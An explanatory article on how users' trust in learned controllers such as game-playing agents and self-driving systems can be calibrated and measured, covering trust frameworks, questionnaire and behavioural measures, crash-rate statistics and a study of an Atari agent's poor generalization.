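# Calibrating users' trust in learned controllers, in games and in driving

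## What does calibrated trust in a learned controller mean?

A learned controller is a program that chooses actions moment by moment, following a rule learned in training. Game-playing agents are learned controllers, and so are the parts of some self-driving systems that decide when to brake, steer or change lane. Most users did not build the controller, but they have to decide how far to trust it when they ride in the car, sit behind the wheel while it steers, or hand over a task and come back later. Their trust is calibrated when it matches how well the controller performs. A driver who trusts the system too much may be looking at a phone when the car meets something it cannot handle, while one who trusts it too little switches off a system that would have driven better than he does. The vocabulary for describing this trust comes from research on autopilots, ships and factory plant, and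 much of it is older than these controllers.

### How a controller learns to act

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the *state* is everything on the screen at one instant: where Pac-Man is, where the ghosts are, and which pellets remain. The *actions* are up, down, left and right. The *reward* is a number the controller receives after each action, in this case the game's score. A *policy* is the rule the controller uses to pick an action in each state.

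For a car on a motorway, the state includes its speed, its lane, and its sensors' estimates of other vehicles' positions and speeds. The actions are amounts of steering, throttle and brake. Driving has no built-in score, so engineers have to write the reward themselves. They might give a point for each second of progress, subtract points for harsh braking, and subtract many more for a crash.

*Reinforcement learning* means training a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The controller starts with a poor policy, often a random one, and shifts toward the actions that paid. (For cars, most of the trial and error has to happen in a simulator.) The difficulty is delay: a move toward a pellet may pay ten points now and cost a life three seconds later. Many methods handle delay by estimating an *action value*, or Q-value, which is the total future reward the controller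 expects if it takes a given action in a given state. That value equals the immediate reward plus the value of the best action in whatever state comes next:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the present state, a the action, r the immediate reward, s′ the next state, and a′ ranges over the actions available there. The factor γ is 1 or slightly less, and a value below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. After every step, training moves the left side toward the right side. Suppose the controller values an action at 60, takes it, receives 1 point, and lands in a state whose best action it values at 64. With γ at 1, the right side is 1 + 64 = 65, so the estimate was 5 too low, and a step size of 0.1 raises it to 60.5. Other methods adjust the policy directly and keep no action values, but they aim to maximize the same total.

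Suppose the car is behind a slow lorry. Staying there earns 1 point a second for the next minute, or 60 in all. Overtaking earns 1.5 points a second, or 90 in all, unless the car crashes, in which case it loses 1,000 points and earns nothing more. If the chance of a crash is 1 in 100, overtaking is worth 0.99 × 90 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 79.1, so the controller pulls out. It would keep doing so until the chance of a crash passed roughly 1 in 36, which no passenger would accept. The training has worked, but the crash penalty is too small. It would have to be about 30 million points before a one-in-a-million risk kept the car in its lane. A high action value therefore means that the controller predicts a lot of reward, and whether that is good for the passenger depends on what the engineers chose to reward.

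Engineers can avoid writing a reward by recording human drivers and training the controller to predict what the human did in each state. This is *imitation learning*, and it tends to produce human-like driving in the states that human drivers get into. But a small error can carry the car into a state that competent drivers seldom reach, such as half a metre over the lane line. The recordings contain few examples to copy there, so the next error is likely to be larger. In reinforcement learning, the controller makes its own mistakes during training and practises recovering from them, but this requires a reward and a simulator that both resemble the real task.

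Both methods produce learned controllers. The older alternative is the hand-written rule: if the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below two seconds, ease off. An engineer can read such a rule and work out, before anyone drives the car, what it will do in a given state. Nobody can read a large neural network in that way, because its policy is spread over a great many numbers that training set. (One car can combine all three approaches, for instance with hand-written limits around a learned planner.)

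### Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour

The idea of calibrating trust in a machine goes back at least to 1987, when Muir wrote that a human supervisor must "set his trust to a level corresponding to" the agent's trustworthiness and then use the agent accordingly. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, credit her with the original work on the subject. A person can go wrong either in setting the trust or in using the agent accordingly.

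Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treat the two steps as separate concepts. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve his or her goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". By this definition, trust is not involved when the person does not depend on the agent for anything. This matters when a volunteer watches an agent play a video game and has no stake in the score.

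Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or even as the act of making oneself vulnerable. Lee and See objected that these definitions confuse trust with the other factors that affect behaviour. They borrowed a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this chain and reliance is the behaviour. A driver may trust the automation and still not engage it, because there is no time or because engaging it isn't worth the effort. Workload and confidence in one's own driving also change reliance without changing trust. Researchers therefore measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing what people do, such as taking over.

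Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. *Misuse* is overreliance, which shows up as failures to monitor the machine. *Disuse* is neglect of a machine that would have helped, which they commonly trace to false alarms. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people left working with it. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after the navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their potential benefits.

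*Overtrust* and *undertrust* are the corresponding errors in attitude. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust that falls short of it. Overtrust can lead to misuse, but the two do not always go together. For example, a driver overtrusts his car without misusing it if he thinks it is infallible but still watches the road because the law requires him to.

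If other things besides trust determine reliance, people can use a system appropriately even when their trust in it is poorly calibrated, so appropriate use is weak evidence of calibration. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) gives a common description of calibrated trust, as trust that exactly matches the system's capabilities and performance, but it is a little too quick to treat the absence of misuse and disuse as a sign of calibration.

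It is also unclear how trust could match trustworthiness, because trust is an attitude and has no obvious unit. Trustworthiness in a given situation can, at least in principle, be a number, such as the share of occasions on which the controller succeeds. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, avoid this problem by comparing a system's actual trustworthiness with the user's belief in its trustworthiness, and they treat calibration as the accuracy of that judgment. Lee and See place belief one step before trust, but belief is easier to compare numerically, since a person can state how often he expects the controller to succeed and someone else can count how often it does.

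### What a user has to go on

Lee and See divide the grounds for trust in automation into three kinds. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its record so far. *Process* is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is what its designers built it for. They report that trust can be quite stable when it is based on several of these grounds, and volatile when it is based on only one.

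Users of a learned controller have little besides its performance on which to base their trust. Its process takes place in a network that even its engineers cannot read line by line. The nearest thing it has to a purpose is a reward or a set of recordings that the user has probably never seen. If Lee and See are right that trust based on a single ground is fragile, trust in a learned controller should be somewhat fragile. Explanations of a controller's decisions are meant to give the user some understanding of its process.

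Lee and See's 2004 framework seems to fit learned controllers reasonably well. Lucas and colleagues argue that it was built for mechanical automation, such as robotic arms on an assembly line, and needs revising for systems that talk, negotiate and build rapport with workers. A policy that steers a car or plays a video game does none of these things. It is opaque in a way that an assembly robot is not, but the user is still dealing with a machine doing a task.

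People already have some degree of trust in a system before they use it. The psychologists Hoff and Bashir divide trust into three layers, which *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes for drivers. *Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust automation, before any contact with the system, and it varies with age, gender, culture and personality. *Situational trust* depends on the circumstances at a given moment, such as the weather, the manoeuvre and the person's self-confidence. *Learned trust* comes from knowledge of the particular system. Some of it forms before the first drive, from news reports, friends or the manual, and the rest develops with use.

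People with a trusting disposition may detect more of an automated system's failures, according to evidence that Lee and See review. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do, but say this possibility needs study.

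Walker and colleagues find the layers useful but object that the line between situational and learned trust is unclear and that researchers use the two terms interchangeably. They prefer to separate *expectations*, which a driver has before using the system, from *calibration*, which covers everything that comes from using it. This distinction describes more clearly how trust develops over time, but "situational trust" is still worth keeping as a term, because someone can know a system well overall and still trust it just as much in the situations where it is weak.

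### Three roles

How much a wrong level of trust matters depends on what the person can do about it. Someone who *delegates* decides beforehand whether to use the controller, as when a player picks which of two agents will play for her or a commuter decides whether to switch the system on. Someone who *supervises* watches the controller and can take over at any time. For a *rider without controls*, the only important decision is whether to get in.

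For cars, these roles correspond roughly to SAE International's levels of driving automation, which run from 0 (none) to 5 (full). According to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, a Level 2 car accelerates, brakes and steers but needs the driver's constant attention. The driver is therefore a supervisor. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines systems at Levels 3 to 5 as performing the complete driving task. Level 3 is an awkward case because the driver may look away but must be ready when the car signals for help. At Level 4, the person may sleep or leave the driver's seat. Kommersant adds that no system had reached Level 5 by early 2026.

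The supervising role is spreading in private cars. S&P Global reports in *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) that BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's update of the 7 Series, and it expects Mercedes-Benz to do much the same with the S-Class and EQS. Both makers are moving to advanced Level 2 systems, which are often hands-free. Liability is a large part of the reason, because the manufacturer bears it at Level 3 and above, while the driver remains responsible at Level 2.

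Supervisors also have to judge their own abilities. Walker and colleagues propose that trust calibration should include a driver's expectation that she can regain control and cope if the automation fails. A driver may therefore leave a mediocre controller running because she is confident she can catch its errors. If her confidence is misplaced, judging the controller accurately will not help her.

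### Right on average, wrong in each

Suppose a controller succeeds in 99% of ordinary situations and 81% of roadworks, and meets the two equally often, so its overall success rate is 90%. (These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic; real driving systems need far higher rates.) Anna has ridden with it for a while and expects it to succeed 90% of the time, whether or not it is in roadworks.

On average, Anna is exactly right. In ordinary situations she undertrusts the controller by 9 points, in roadworks she overtrusts it by 9 points, and the two errors cancel. If t is what she expects in a situation, p is the controller's actual rate there, and w is the share of situations of that kind, then her average error is the sum of w × (t − p):

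0.5 × (90 − 99) + 0.5 × (90 − 81) = 0

Anna's trust lacks *resolution*, meaning that it does not differ between the situations the controller handles well and those it handles badly. Her trust stays the same at the roadworks, even though the controller's performance drops by 18 points there. Lee and See describe poor resolution as a large range of capability that maps onto a small range of trust. They use a separate term, temporal specificity, for trust that follows changes in context from moment to moment. A driver's trust has both properties if it falls at the first traffic cone and recovers after the last one.

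Anna's perfect average also depends on the situations she happens to encounter. If she changes jobs and only one situation in ten on her new route involves roadworks, the controller's overall rate becomes 97.2% and she undertrusts it by 7.2 points on average, even though neither the controller nor her opinion of it has changed. A figure for average calibration therefore applies to a particular user, controller and mix of situations, and may not hold for a different mix.

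To see how much resolution helps, suppose users hand over control whenever they expect the controller to do better than they would. This is close to what Cancro and colleagues call complementary performance, where the human goes along with the agent when it is likely to do better and overrules it when it is likely to do worse. Ben expects the controller to succeed 96% of the time in ordinary situations and 78% in roadworks. Both estimates are 3 points too low, but the 18-point difference between them is right. Clara also has the difference right, but her estimates are both 10 points too low. Assume that each user's own success rate is the same in both kinds of situation, and that all failures are equally bad. The last two columns give the share of situations that end well, first for users who succeed 88% of the time when they drive and then for users who succeed 95% of the time.

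| User | Expects in ordinary situations | Expects in roadworks | Result if own rate is 88% | Result if own rate is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Ben | 96% | 78% | 93.5% | 97.0% |
| Clara | 89% | 71% | 93.5% | 95.0% |
| Perfectly calibrated | 99% | 81% | 93.5% | 97.0% |

If Anna is the weaker driver, her trust leads to misuse, because she hands over everywhere, including in the roadworks, where she would have done better herself. If she is the stronger driver, the same trust leads to disuse, because she never hands over and loses the controller's 99% success rate in ordinary situations. Ben's average trust is less accurate than Anna's, but his results are as good as those of someone with perfect calibration. Clara shows that resolution is not enough by itself, because if her own success rate is 95%, her pessimism keeps her from ever handing over.

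A passenger who can only accept or refuse a whole journey needs the average for that journey, and Anna's 90% is good enough for such a passenger as long as the mix of situations stays the same. A supervisor needs to know how the figure differs between situations before the roadworks begin.

Even Ben's two numbers are averages. His "ordinary situations" include dry roads at noon and wet ones at dusk, and the controller may be much worse at one than the other. Cancro and colleagues make the same point about test results. A user who knows that an agent was right in 99% of tests still doesn't know whether it will be right in the current case, or whether that case resembles the training cases at all. Walker and colleagues also hold that trust can be well calibrated in some situations and poorly in others, and they think research has neglected the question of what counts as a situation. An engineer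 can often identify the conditions under which hand-written rules stop working. A learned controller's failures may not fit any category that a driver would recognise. A user might distinguish ordinary driving from roadworks, for example, when the failures depend on low sun or the colour of a barrier.

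## How can calibration be measured?

The example gave both the success rate Anna expected in roadworks and the controller's actual rate, so it was easy to calculate that she overtrusted it by 9 points. In a real study, researchers have to measure each rate separately. Most existing measures concern only the user, and several use units that can't be subtracted from a success rate.

### Questionnaires

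Researchers usually find out how much people trust a machine by asking them. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. The most popular questionnaire is the scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has seven statements that express trust and five that express distrust, and respondents rate each from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, so many researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 into a single score.

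Scharowski and colleagues tested whether this average makes sense. They showed 1,485 people in the United States two staged videos, one of an automated car and one of a chatbot. Each person saw one system work and the other fail. The failing car approached a crosswalk and did not seem to slow for a pedestrian. A model with a single trust score fitted the answers badly. A model with separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, although one of the main indices of fit still missed its target. The two scores correlated at −0.70, well short of the −1 expected of exact opposites. This separation may instead arise because people respond differently to negatively worded items, whatever the items are about, as Walker and colleagues mention in their 2023 review.

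Scores on the scale differed between the working and failing systems, with an effect size about three times the usual threshold for a large effect. But it is easy to notice that a car nearly hit someone, and the viewers had nothing at stake.

Hoffman and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, compiled a trust scale for AI systems that explain their outputs. They took most of its items from a questionnaire by Cahour and Forzy, who studied cruise control, and some of these items also appear in Jian's scale. They mainly criticized the way researchers administer existing scales once, after the task, as if trust were fixed. They recommended repeating the scale, or a few items from it, after individual trials. Measuring resolution requires these repeated ratings, because a single rating at the end of a drive cannot show whether trust fell at the roadworks.

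A questionnaire measures trust, not calibration, however often researchers repeat it. Suppose an explanation raises the average trust rating from 4 to 5 out of 7. If the controller is better than people had thought, the explanation may have helped them, but if it is worse, the explanation has misled them. The score rises by the same amount in both cases, so researchers also have to measure how well the controller performs to tell them apart.

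*How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) tries to assess calibration without that second measurement. It treats the low end of a trust scale as undertrust, the very top as possible overtrust, and the moderate-to-high range as healthy. This is reasonable for flagging possible problems, which is roughly how the paper uses it for surveys about police facial recognition and biometric payment. But it would also classify moderate trust in a controller that fails half the time as healthy, when that is too much trust.

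*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that self-reports are not enough and that researchers should also measure whether an explanation changes what people do.

### Predicting the next action

One behavioural test is to stop the controller and ask the user what it will do next. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), participants watched a 10-second clip of an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II, then picked one of three descriptions of its next action or "I don't know". They filled in a 5-point trust scale afterwards, so the study measured understanding and trust separately. It also hypothesised that better understanding would promote trust, but this shouldn't hold for every agent, because someone who comes to understand a bad agent should trust it less.

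The usual score is the hit rate, the share of a person's predictions that match the agent's actions, as *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes. It should be compared with a baseline, because guessing among three options already gives about 33%. If a car keeps its lane in 95 moments out of 100, a person who always answers "it will keep its lane" scores 95% and may know nothing else about the car. Hoffman and colleagues suggest examining both typical and atypical cases, and counting misses and false alarms as well as hits, which would show that this person never predicts the exceptions.

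A bigger problem with this test is that predicting a controller's actions is different from knowing how far to trust it. A passenger may foresee that the car will pull out to overtake a lorry but have no idea whether that is safe. Conversely, a club chess player can't predict a strong program's next move but can be quite sure that it will win. The test measures what the user knows about the policy, which helps calibration only if she can also tell good actions from bad ones.

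### Choosing between agents, and paying for the choice

Researchers can also show people two agents and ask which one they would rather have act for them. This tests whether users rank the agents correctly but reveals little about how much they trust either. If one agent succeeds 90% of the time and the other 60%, a user who believes the figures are 99% and 95% will choose correctly while overtrusting both. A correct ranking may be enough for someone buying a car, but a supervisor has to know when the better agent will fail.

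In a paid delegation test, such as one in a gridworld (a board of squares on which an agent moves step by step), the participant's payment depends on whether she hands the task over and how it turns out. Because she has something to lose, her answer is closer to trust as Lee and See define it than it would be without payment.

A carefully designed delegation choice can measure trust as a probability. Suppose a participant can have £1 if the controller succeeds, or a lottery ticket that pays £1 with a 70% chance. Both options carry the same prize and the same kind of risk, so she should choose whichever she thinks is more likely to pay. By varying the ticket's chance, the researcher can find the point at which she switches. If she switches at 85%, she thinks the controller has about an 85% chance of success, which the researcher can compare directly with its actual success rate. Offering a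 certain 70p instead of the ticket would be less reliable, because people often dislike risk and she might take the money even if she expected the controller to succeed 80% of the time.

The result is harder to interpret if the user's alternative to delegating is doing the task herself, because her choice then also depends on how good she thinks she is at it. Losing a pound is also a poor substitute for a crash.

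### Taking over

A supervisor repeatedly chooses whether to intervene while the controller is running. Cancro and colleagues distinguish a *missed intervention*, where the person goes along with an agent that is wrong, from a *bad intervention*, where the person overrules an agent that is right. A simple count of takeovers mixes good interventions with bad ones.

Suppose a controller meets 100 situations and would fail in 10 of them. David and Ella each supervise it through all 100, and each takes over 10 times.

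| | David | Ella |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Failures caught | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Hit rate | 20% | 80% |
| Needless takeovers | 8 of 90 | 2 of 90 |
| False-alarm rate | 8.9% | 2.2% |

The *hit rate* is the share of would-be failures in which the person took over. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of situations the controller would have handled in which the person took over anyway. David and Ella both left the controller running 90% of the time, which is how often it would have succeeded, so on average both look perfectly calibrated. But David let 8 failures through, while Ella let through 2. If David had taken over 10 times at random, he would have caught 1 failure on average, so he did only slightly better than chance.

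Both rates are necessary because a driver who never lets the controller drive has a hit rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives 0 points for him, 11 for David and 78 for Ella. This difference is a rough measure of the resolution of a driver's reliance, not of trust itself.

David's takeovers are an imperfect measure of his trust in the controller. He may have distrusted it in all the right places but been too slow to act, or he may have been looking at his phone. He may also have taken over on some easy bends because he enjoys driving. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that researchers nonetheless measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, typically by varying how trustworthy the AI is and seeing how far people rely on it.

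Counting hits is also difficult in practice, because the researcher must know which situations the controller would have failed in if the driver had left it alone. In a simulator, she can restore the situation and run it again without the driver, but on a road she can't observe what the car would have done if the driver hadn't braked.

### Watching the road

A driver who trusts the car less will probably look at the road more. Unlike a questionnaire, eye-tracking can measure this continuously without interrupting the drive. Walker and colleagues cite a study by Hergeth and colleagues that found a strong relationship between drivers' reported trust and how often they checked on the automation.

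Gaze does not always reflect trust, though, even when no law makes a driver watch the road. In a 2013 simulator study by Helldin and colleagues, some drivers had a display of seven bars showing how able the car was to keep driving itself. According to Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, these drivers trusted the car less than drivers without the display, yet spent less time looking at the road and took over faster when they had to. A researcher with only the gaze data would have concluded that the display made drivers more trusting, and might have called it dangerous. It seems more likely that the drivers checked the bars and looked up when they needed to.

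### Subtracting trustworthiness from trust

Once a study has a figure for trust and a figure for performance, the simplest measure of calibration is the signed gap between them:

Δ = t − p

Here t and p are the expected and actual success rates in a given situation, as in Anna's case. Since neither figure is exact, the researcher also sets a tolerance τ:

- if Δ is greater than τ, the user overtrusts the controller
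- if Δ is less than −τ, the user undertrusts it
- if Δ lies between −τ and τ, the user's trust counts as calibrated

With a tolerance of 5 points, Anna's gap of 9 in roadworks counts as overtrust, and Ben's gap of −3 falls within the tolerance. If the controller's true rate in roadworks is 81%, the researcher needs about 240 independent trials there to estimate it to within 5 points with 95% confidence.

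In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built this gap and threshold into a working system, and their results show how the method can go wrong. The system was a chatbot, not a controller, and 15 people used it for tasks in hiring, finance or law. The designers used the language model's score on a general benchmark, 0.925, as the starting value for trustworthiness. They rescaled users' questionnaire answers from 1–7 to 0–1, which gave starting trust values between 0.540 and 0.746. All 15 people therefore began in "undertrust" before using the chatbot, even though they had described themselves as fairly trusting.

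On this scale, an answer of 5 out of 7 becomes 0.67. But there is no reason to think that a person who ticks 5 expects the chatbot to be right 67% of the time, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown the two scales to be comparable. They also set the strictest tolerance for legal tasks, where mistakes would matter most, so that the system would step in more readily there. But legal tasks exceeded their tolerance least often, in 64% of steps compared with 82% in finance, because the gaps in law happened to be smaller.

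Ding and colleagues conclude that a system should act on the underlying evidence, not on the difference between two scores. That may be right for deciding how to correct a user's trust, since the difference doesn't show which score is wrong. But subtracting one score from the other is a sound way to measure calibration if both are success rates. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) comes closer to this. It asked participants to estimate a medical AI's accuracy, then compared their estimates with its overall accuracy and with its accuracy on the cases they had seen. The two comparisons can give different results. Someone who sees a controller succeed 9 times out of 10 and expects 90% has judged the evidence correctly, but still overtrusts the controller if its true success rate is 81%.

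### Drivers compared with engineers

The true rate may be unknown for a car still in development. Walker and colleagues' 2020 study therefore used the opinions of the car's engineers instead. The car was a modified Renault Twizy, which its developers meant to drive itself around a Dutch university campus at Level 4.

Three engineers viewed nine urban scenarios from above and rated from 1 to 5 how reliably the finished car would handle each. Sixty-two students and employees of the University of Twente, none of whom had used an automated vehicle before, then experienced the same scenarios in a driving simulator. The simulation paused just before the car had to respond to each situation, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that the car could handle it.

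| Scenario | Drivers' median | Engineers' median | Drivers compared with engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 3 | 4 | Lower |
| Crosswalk | 3 | 4 | Lower |
| Roadblock | 3 | 4 | Lower |
| Junction | 4 | 3 | Higher |
| Uphill | 5 | 4 | Higher |
| Obstacle | 4 | 4 | No significant difference |
| Curve | 4 | 4 | No significant difference |
| Car | 4 | 4 | No significant difference |
| Roundabout | 4 | 4 | No significant difference |

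Walker and colleagues read the lower ratings as undertrust and the higher ones as overtrust. As with Anna, averaging over all the scenarios would have hidden most of this. The overtrust is more worrying. At the junction, most drivers expected the car to cross safely, while the engineers worried that it might not detect a crossing truck. On the hill, the engineers worried about oncoming traffic.

The engineers may have been wrong, which seriously weakens the comparison. Walker and colleagues say that the car's objective reliability was unknown, so the study measures disagreement between drivers and engineers, not calibration. They also don't describe the car's controller as a learned one. The statistical test treated the engineers' median as a known value, although it came from three people who did not always agree. For the roundabout, the median was 4 and the standard deviation 1.7, which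 fits ratings of 1, 4 and 5. A rating of 1 meant that the car should ideally never encounter the situation. The drivers' agreement with that median is therefore weak evidence that their trust was well calibrated.

A matching median also does not show that individual drivers were well calibrated. The drivers' ratings had standard deviations of about 1 on a five-point scale, so even in the scenarios where the median matched, some drivers gave much higher ratings than the engineers and others much lower.

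In the same study, participants' general trust in automated vehicles rose over the session from 4.13 to 4.36 on a seven-point scale, without evidence of better calibration. They had watched the car drive through quiet streets but had not seen it handle any of the nine situations.

### Is calibration an objective quantity?

In their 2023 review, Walker and colleagues argue that calibration is, in practice, an assessment of the balance between trust and what the automation can do. They think studying this assessment tells researchers more about how, why and when people use automation than an objective measurement would. On this view, calibration is a continuing mental process, because drivers keep meeting new situations and have to adjust. For example, a driver who gets ready to take the wheel because she expects the car to ask her soon may be well calibrated, even though nobody has calculated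 the gap between her trust and the car's abilities.

Checking calibration directly requires independent evidence of the system's performance, because a person's belief that her trust is calibrated may be wrong. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, who each rated a system of their own choice. The more they trusted it, the more they felt that their trust matched its performance (a standardised coefficient of 0.631). Rehman did not measure any system's performance, and acknowledges that people who trust a system may simply feel confident in their trust, even when it is excessive. If so, asking drivers whether their trust is well calibrated would largely measure their trust again.

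Rehman's position is stronger, and one of Walker and colleagues' own examples supports it. They say that a driver who distrusts a car that drives safely and lawfully is poorly calibrated. The driver would presumably disagree, but she is wrong because of how the car drives, and someone has to check that. Walker and colleagues are right that a gap does not explain how a driver came to her level of trust, but this is a reason to study that process as well as the gap. They themselves ask researchers to state how they measured trust in relation to the automation's performance.

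Benk and Sokol raise an objection that is harder to answer. Measuring calibration assumes that someone can say which outputs were correct, that the standard for correctness doesn't change, and that the goals of the task are settled. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The AI correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures his head. Whether he trusted the AI too much depends on what he needed it to be right about, which is unclear.

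This objection largely does not apply to games. The score defines success in Pacman or Amidar, and a researcher can let the controller play thousands of rounds and count how often it succeeds. Nor does it apply to collisions in driving, since there is little dispute that they are failures. It is harder to say whether a car should have waited longer for a hesitant pedestrian, and two passengers on the same ride may disagree about whether it drove well. Researchers studying trust in a car therefore have to define failure, and a driver whose trust is well calibrated for collisions may still trust the rest of the car's driving too much or too little.

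## Why is watching a learned controller a poor guide to what it can do?

A passenger, unlike a researcher testing a game-playing agent, can judge a controller only by her own rides, usually on the same few roads. Those rides can mislead her because the controller may fail too rarely for her to have seen it, or may drive well in the situations she knows and badly in others that look almost the same.

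### A hundred faultless rides

Suppose a controller fails on a share p of rides, and that each ride is an independent trial. The chance of n rides in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, look for the p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

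p ≈ 3/n

The *rule of three* puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure, so 100 faultless rides exclude only rates above about 3%. If the controller failed on 1 ride in 100, 37% of passengers would still see no failure in their first 100 rides.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate could be one in a million. A passenger who has had 100 faultless rides may expect the controller to fail once in 50 rides or practically never, and her experience is compatible with both.

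She knows even less about situations that seldom come up. If only 10 of her 100 rides went through roadworks, the upper bound on the failure rate there is 26%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the rule of three is too crude for so few trials.) The controller in Anna's example failed in 19% of roadworks, yet it would get through 10 of them without a failure about 12% of the time.

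The rule assumes the trials are independent. A hundred rides to work on dry mornings share the same road, light and traffic, so they amount to fewer than 100 independent trials. The rule also assumes the controller stays the same, so rides from before a software update count only if the update made the controller no worse.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to road deaths, with each mile as a trial. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in America. To show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, a self-driving car would have to cover 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a passenger who rode 12,000 miles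 a year would need about 23,000 years.

Real cars will eventually be involved in deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet with an imperfect record would have to drive. They repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes, which are much more common.

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
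|---|---|---|---|
| that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| what the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| that the rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet as safe as human drivers would be involved in 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, and it takes that many deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%. A safer fleet would have to drive even further to reach 96. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish a car's safety before it went on sale. They called their figures optimistic, partly because they treated the human death rate as fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994.

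The robotaxi operator Waymo now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, which is close to the smallest of these figures for deaths. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, puts the American death rate for 2024 at 1.20 per 100 million miles, which would lower the minimum to 250 million. But the minimum applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's main comparison groups fatal crashes with those that cause serious injury. Its cars had about 3 crashes in this combined group, where average human drivers would have had about 58. That is strong evidence about serious crashes in general but much weaker evidence about deaths. The miles also come from a series of software releases, which Waymo approves separately, so they are not a test of one unchanging controller.

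A short driving record with no deaths can sound more impressive than it is. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found no fatal crashes in federal reports on Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles on their own in that period, according to the motoring site The Drive. By the rule of three, 50 million miles without a death exclude only death rates above 6 per 100 million miles, five times the American average.

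A fleet's record is still a far better guide than a passenger's own rides, especially for common kinds of crash. But as of December 2025, Scanlon and colleagues knew of only one company, their own, that had released enough data for a rigorous analysis.

### Small changes to a familiar game

A long record helps less if the next situation differs from all the earlier ones. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in Amidar, an Atari game much like Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of tracks and earns points for each segment the first time she crosses it. Five enemies patrol the grid, and the game ends when one touches her. The agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the pixels on the screen. The design was state of the art in 2018 but no longer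 is.

In training, every game began from the same position, and the enemies followed a fixed timetable. An agent that always takes its highest-valued action will therefore play the same game every time, so watching it play 1,000 games counts as only one trial under the rule of three.

Witty and colleagues built a version of Amidar that let them change one thing at a time before play began. They removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy along its path, added a segment of track, marked up to four segments as already crossed, or started the player somewhere else. A person who understood the game would easily adapt to any of these changes.

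The agent did worst when some segments were already crossed or when it started from a new position. It mostly stood still, and often crossed no segments before the game ended. In one example, marking one segment as crossed cut its reward to about a tenth, even though this left the player closer to finishing the level. Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each altered game to check whether these games were harder. The new agents earned 77% of the original agent's normal reward when some segments were already crossed, and 90% from new starting positions. Since the altered games were playable, the original agent failed because of what it had learned.

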